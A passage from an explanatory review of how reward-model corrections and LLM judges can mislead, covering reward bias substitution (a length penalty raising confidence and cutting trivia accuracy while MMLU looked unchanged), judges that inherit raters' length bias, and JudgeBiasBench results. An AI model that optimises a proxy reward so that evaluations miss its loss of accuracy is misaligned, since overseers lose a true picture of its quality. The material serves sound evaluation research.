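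| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed (0–1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers by 17%, as intended. But the model also got 15 more of every 100 trivia questions wrong, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Confidence and accuracy did not change in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused these changes. Sycophancy did not change significantly. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction had worked.

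Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the training pressure moved from length to confidence, which they call reward bias substitution. A simpler possible explanation is that shorter answers have less room for hedges and for working out the answer. Confidence rose by only 0.04, so that increase seems unlikely to explain the whole loss of accuracy. Rewarding hedges alongside the length penalty and checking whether accuracy recovers would help separate the two explanations. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so the size of the loss may not carry over to others.

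Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar pattern with R-DPO, an existing correction for length. At its published strength, R-DPO cut their smaller model's answers to 138 tokens but raised the markdown rate to 70%, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO.

### Why a fixed set of answers can hide the damage

Researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answer pairs. During training, though, the reward model scores whatever the language model writes, and the correction can have a different effect on those answers.

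Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set can't reveal this difference. In their example, the reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, and the correction removes length. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between length and quality in the answers that the language model writes before training. Removing length then changes the trained model's quality by

$$-\frac{\rho}{\beta}$$

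With $\beta = 1$, quality rises by half a standard deviation if longer answers tend to be worse ($\rho = -0.5$) and falls by the same amount if they tend to be better ($\rho = 0.5$). The reward model is the same in both cases, so it gets the same scores on the fixed set.

The correction changes confidence in the same way, depending on how confidence correlates with length. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another irrelevant feature as substitution, even a decrease, if true quality doesn't improve.

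They also retested a published length correction. Across all answers to one set of questions, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four state-of-the-art reward models tested now tended to score longer answers lower. Training depends on comparisons between answers to the same question, so the near-zero overall correlation was misleading.

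Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on such corrections to reward models. None reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without changing some other feature or lowering quality. The reviewers recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different language models, or to select from their answers, and then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting answers.

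### LLM judges that share the raters' mistakes

Researchers commonly validate an LLM judge by how often it agrees with human ratings. If a hidden factor influences those ratings, this check favours a judge that responds to the same factor.

Suppose experts know which answer is more accurate in each of 100 pairs. The longer answer is more accurate in 60 pairs and the shorter one in 40. Raters choose correctly in all 60 pairs where the longer answer is more accurate, but in 20 of the other 40 they wrongly choose the longer answer because of its length.

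| Judge | Chooses the more accurate answer | Agrees with the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Always finds the more accurate answer | 100 | 80 |
| Makes the same mistakes as the raters | 80 | 100 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 60 | 80 |

A perfect judge of accuracy agrees with the raters no more often than a judge that only counts words, and the judge that reproduces the raters' mistakes agrees with them most often. A researcher who used agreement to choose or train a judge would therefore get one that shares the raters' preference for length. To validate a judge of accuracy, she needs pairs of answers for which experts have established the correct one, including enough pairs in which the shorter or less confident answer is correct. Agreement with raters is the right measure if the judge's only job is to predict how such people will vote.

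### What JudgeBiasBench measures

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which tests whether an irrelevant change reverses a judge's correct verdict. The benchmark was built from pairs of answers that people had already compared. For seven of its twelve biases, including length, confident tone and attractive formatting, a language model added the feature to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. Other tests swapped the order of the answers, added a claim that 90% of people prefer the worse one, or began the better answer with a statement of the writer's gender or race. For the rewritten pairs and those with a stated identity, a second model checked that the better answer was still better.

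The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate,

$$\frac{\text{correct verdicts that become wrong after the change}}{\text{all verdicts that were correct before it}}$$

If a judge is right about 400 of 500 pairs and then gets 60 of those 400 wrong, its rate is 15%. The table shows four of the 18 judges.

| Judge | Correct before the change | Bias sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% |
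| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 66.1% | 42.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 23.3% |

The last two are reward models that agreed with people almost equally often on the original pairs, but irrelevant changes reversed the second model's verdicts twice as often as the first's. Agreement with human choices would not have revealed this difference. Lamparth and colleagues also used the Skywork model. A confident tone reversed only 6.3% of its correct verdicts, so this test would have given little warning of the overconfidence that followed the length penalty.

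The rate is flawed as an absolute measure because it counts verdicts that go from right to wrong but not the reverse, so a judge that is merely inconsistent also appears biased. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong ones to correct, a net loss of only about two points in accuracy. Prometheus changed 1,251 and 352, which is much clearer evidence of bias. A verdict counts as correct if it matches the original human choice, so any hidden factor in those choices carries over into the benchmark. The general-purpose models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to how current ones would do.

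### Questions to ask when people preferred model A

- **Which version did people rate?** The version that won may not be the one on offer, as with Llama 4. It also helps to know how many versions the developer tried before publishing a score.
- **Who rated the answers, and to which questions?** Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, warn that the choice of questions, the user population and self-selection all influence the French site's votes. Schools and universities use the site widely, so its ranking may not suit a law firm.
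- **What did the raters judge, and could they check it?** A preference for A is weak evidence of accuracy if raters had no source to consult and little time.
- **Did the developer train A on similar ratings?** If so, the win may partly reflect habits that the training taught. Public votes can serve both purposes. In a small survey of people who had requested the French site's data, about a third said that they mainly used it to train models.
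- **How did the answers differ in length, formatting and tone?** Check whether A still leads among pairs with similar style.
- **Did A also do better on a test that doesn't depend on anyone's impression?** The test should resemble the intended use. MMLU missed the loss of accuracy in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, and open-ended questions revealed it.
- **Did people do the rating, or did an LLM judge stand in for them?** If it was a judge, ask whether anyone tested it on pairs in which the correct answer was the shorter or less confident one.
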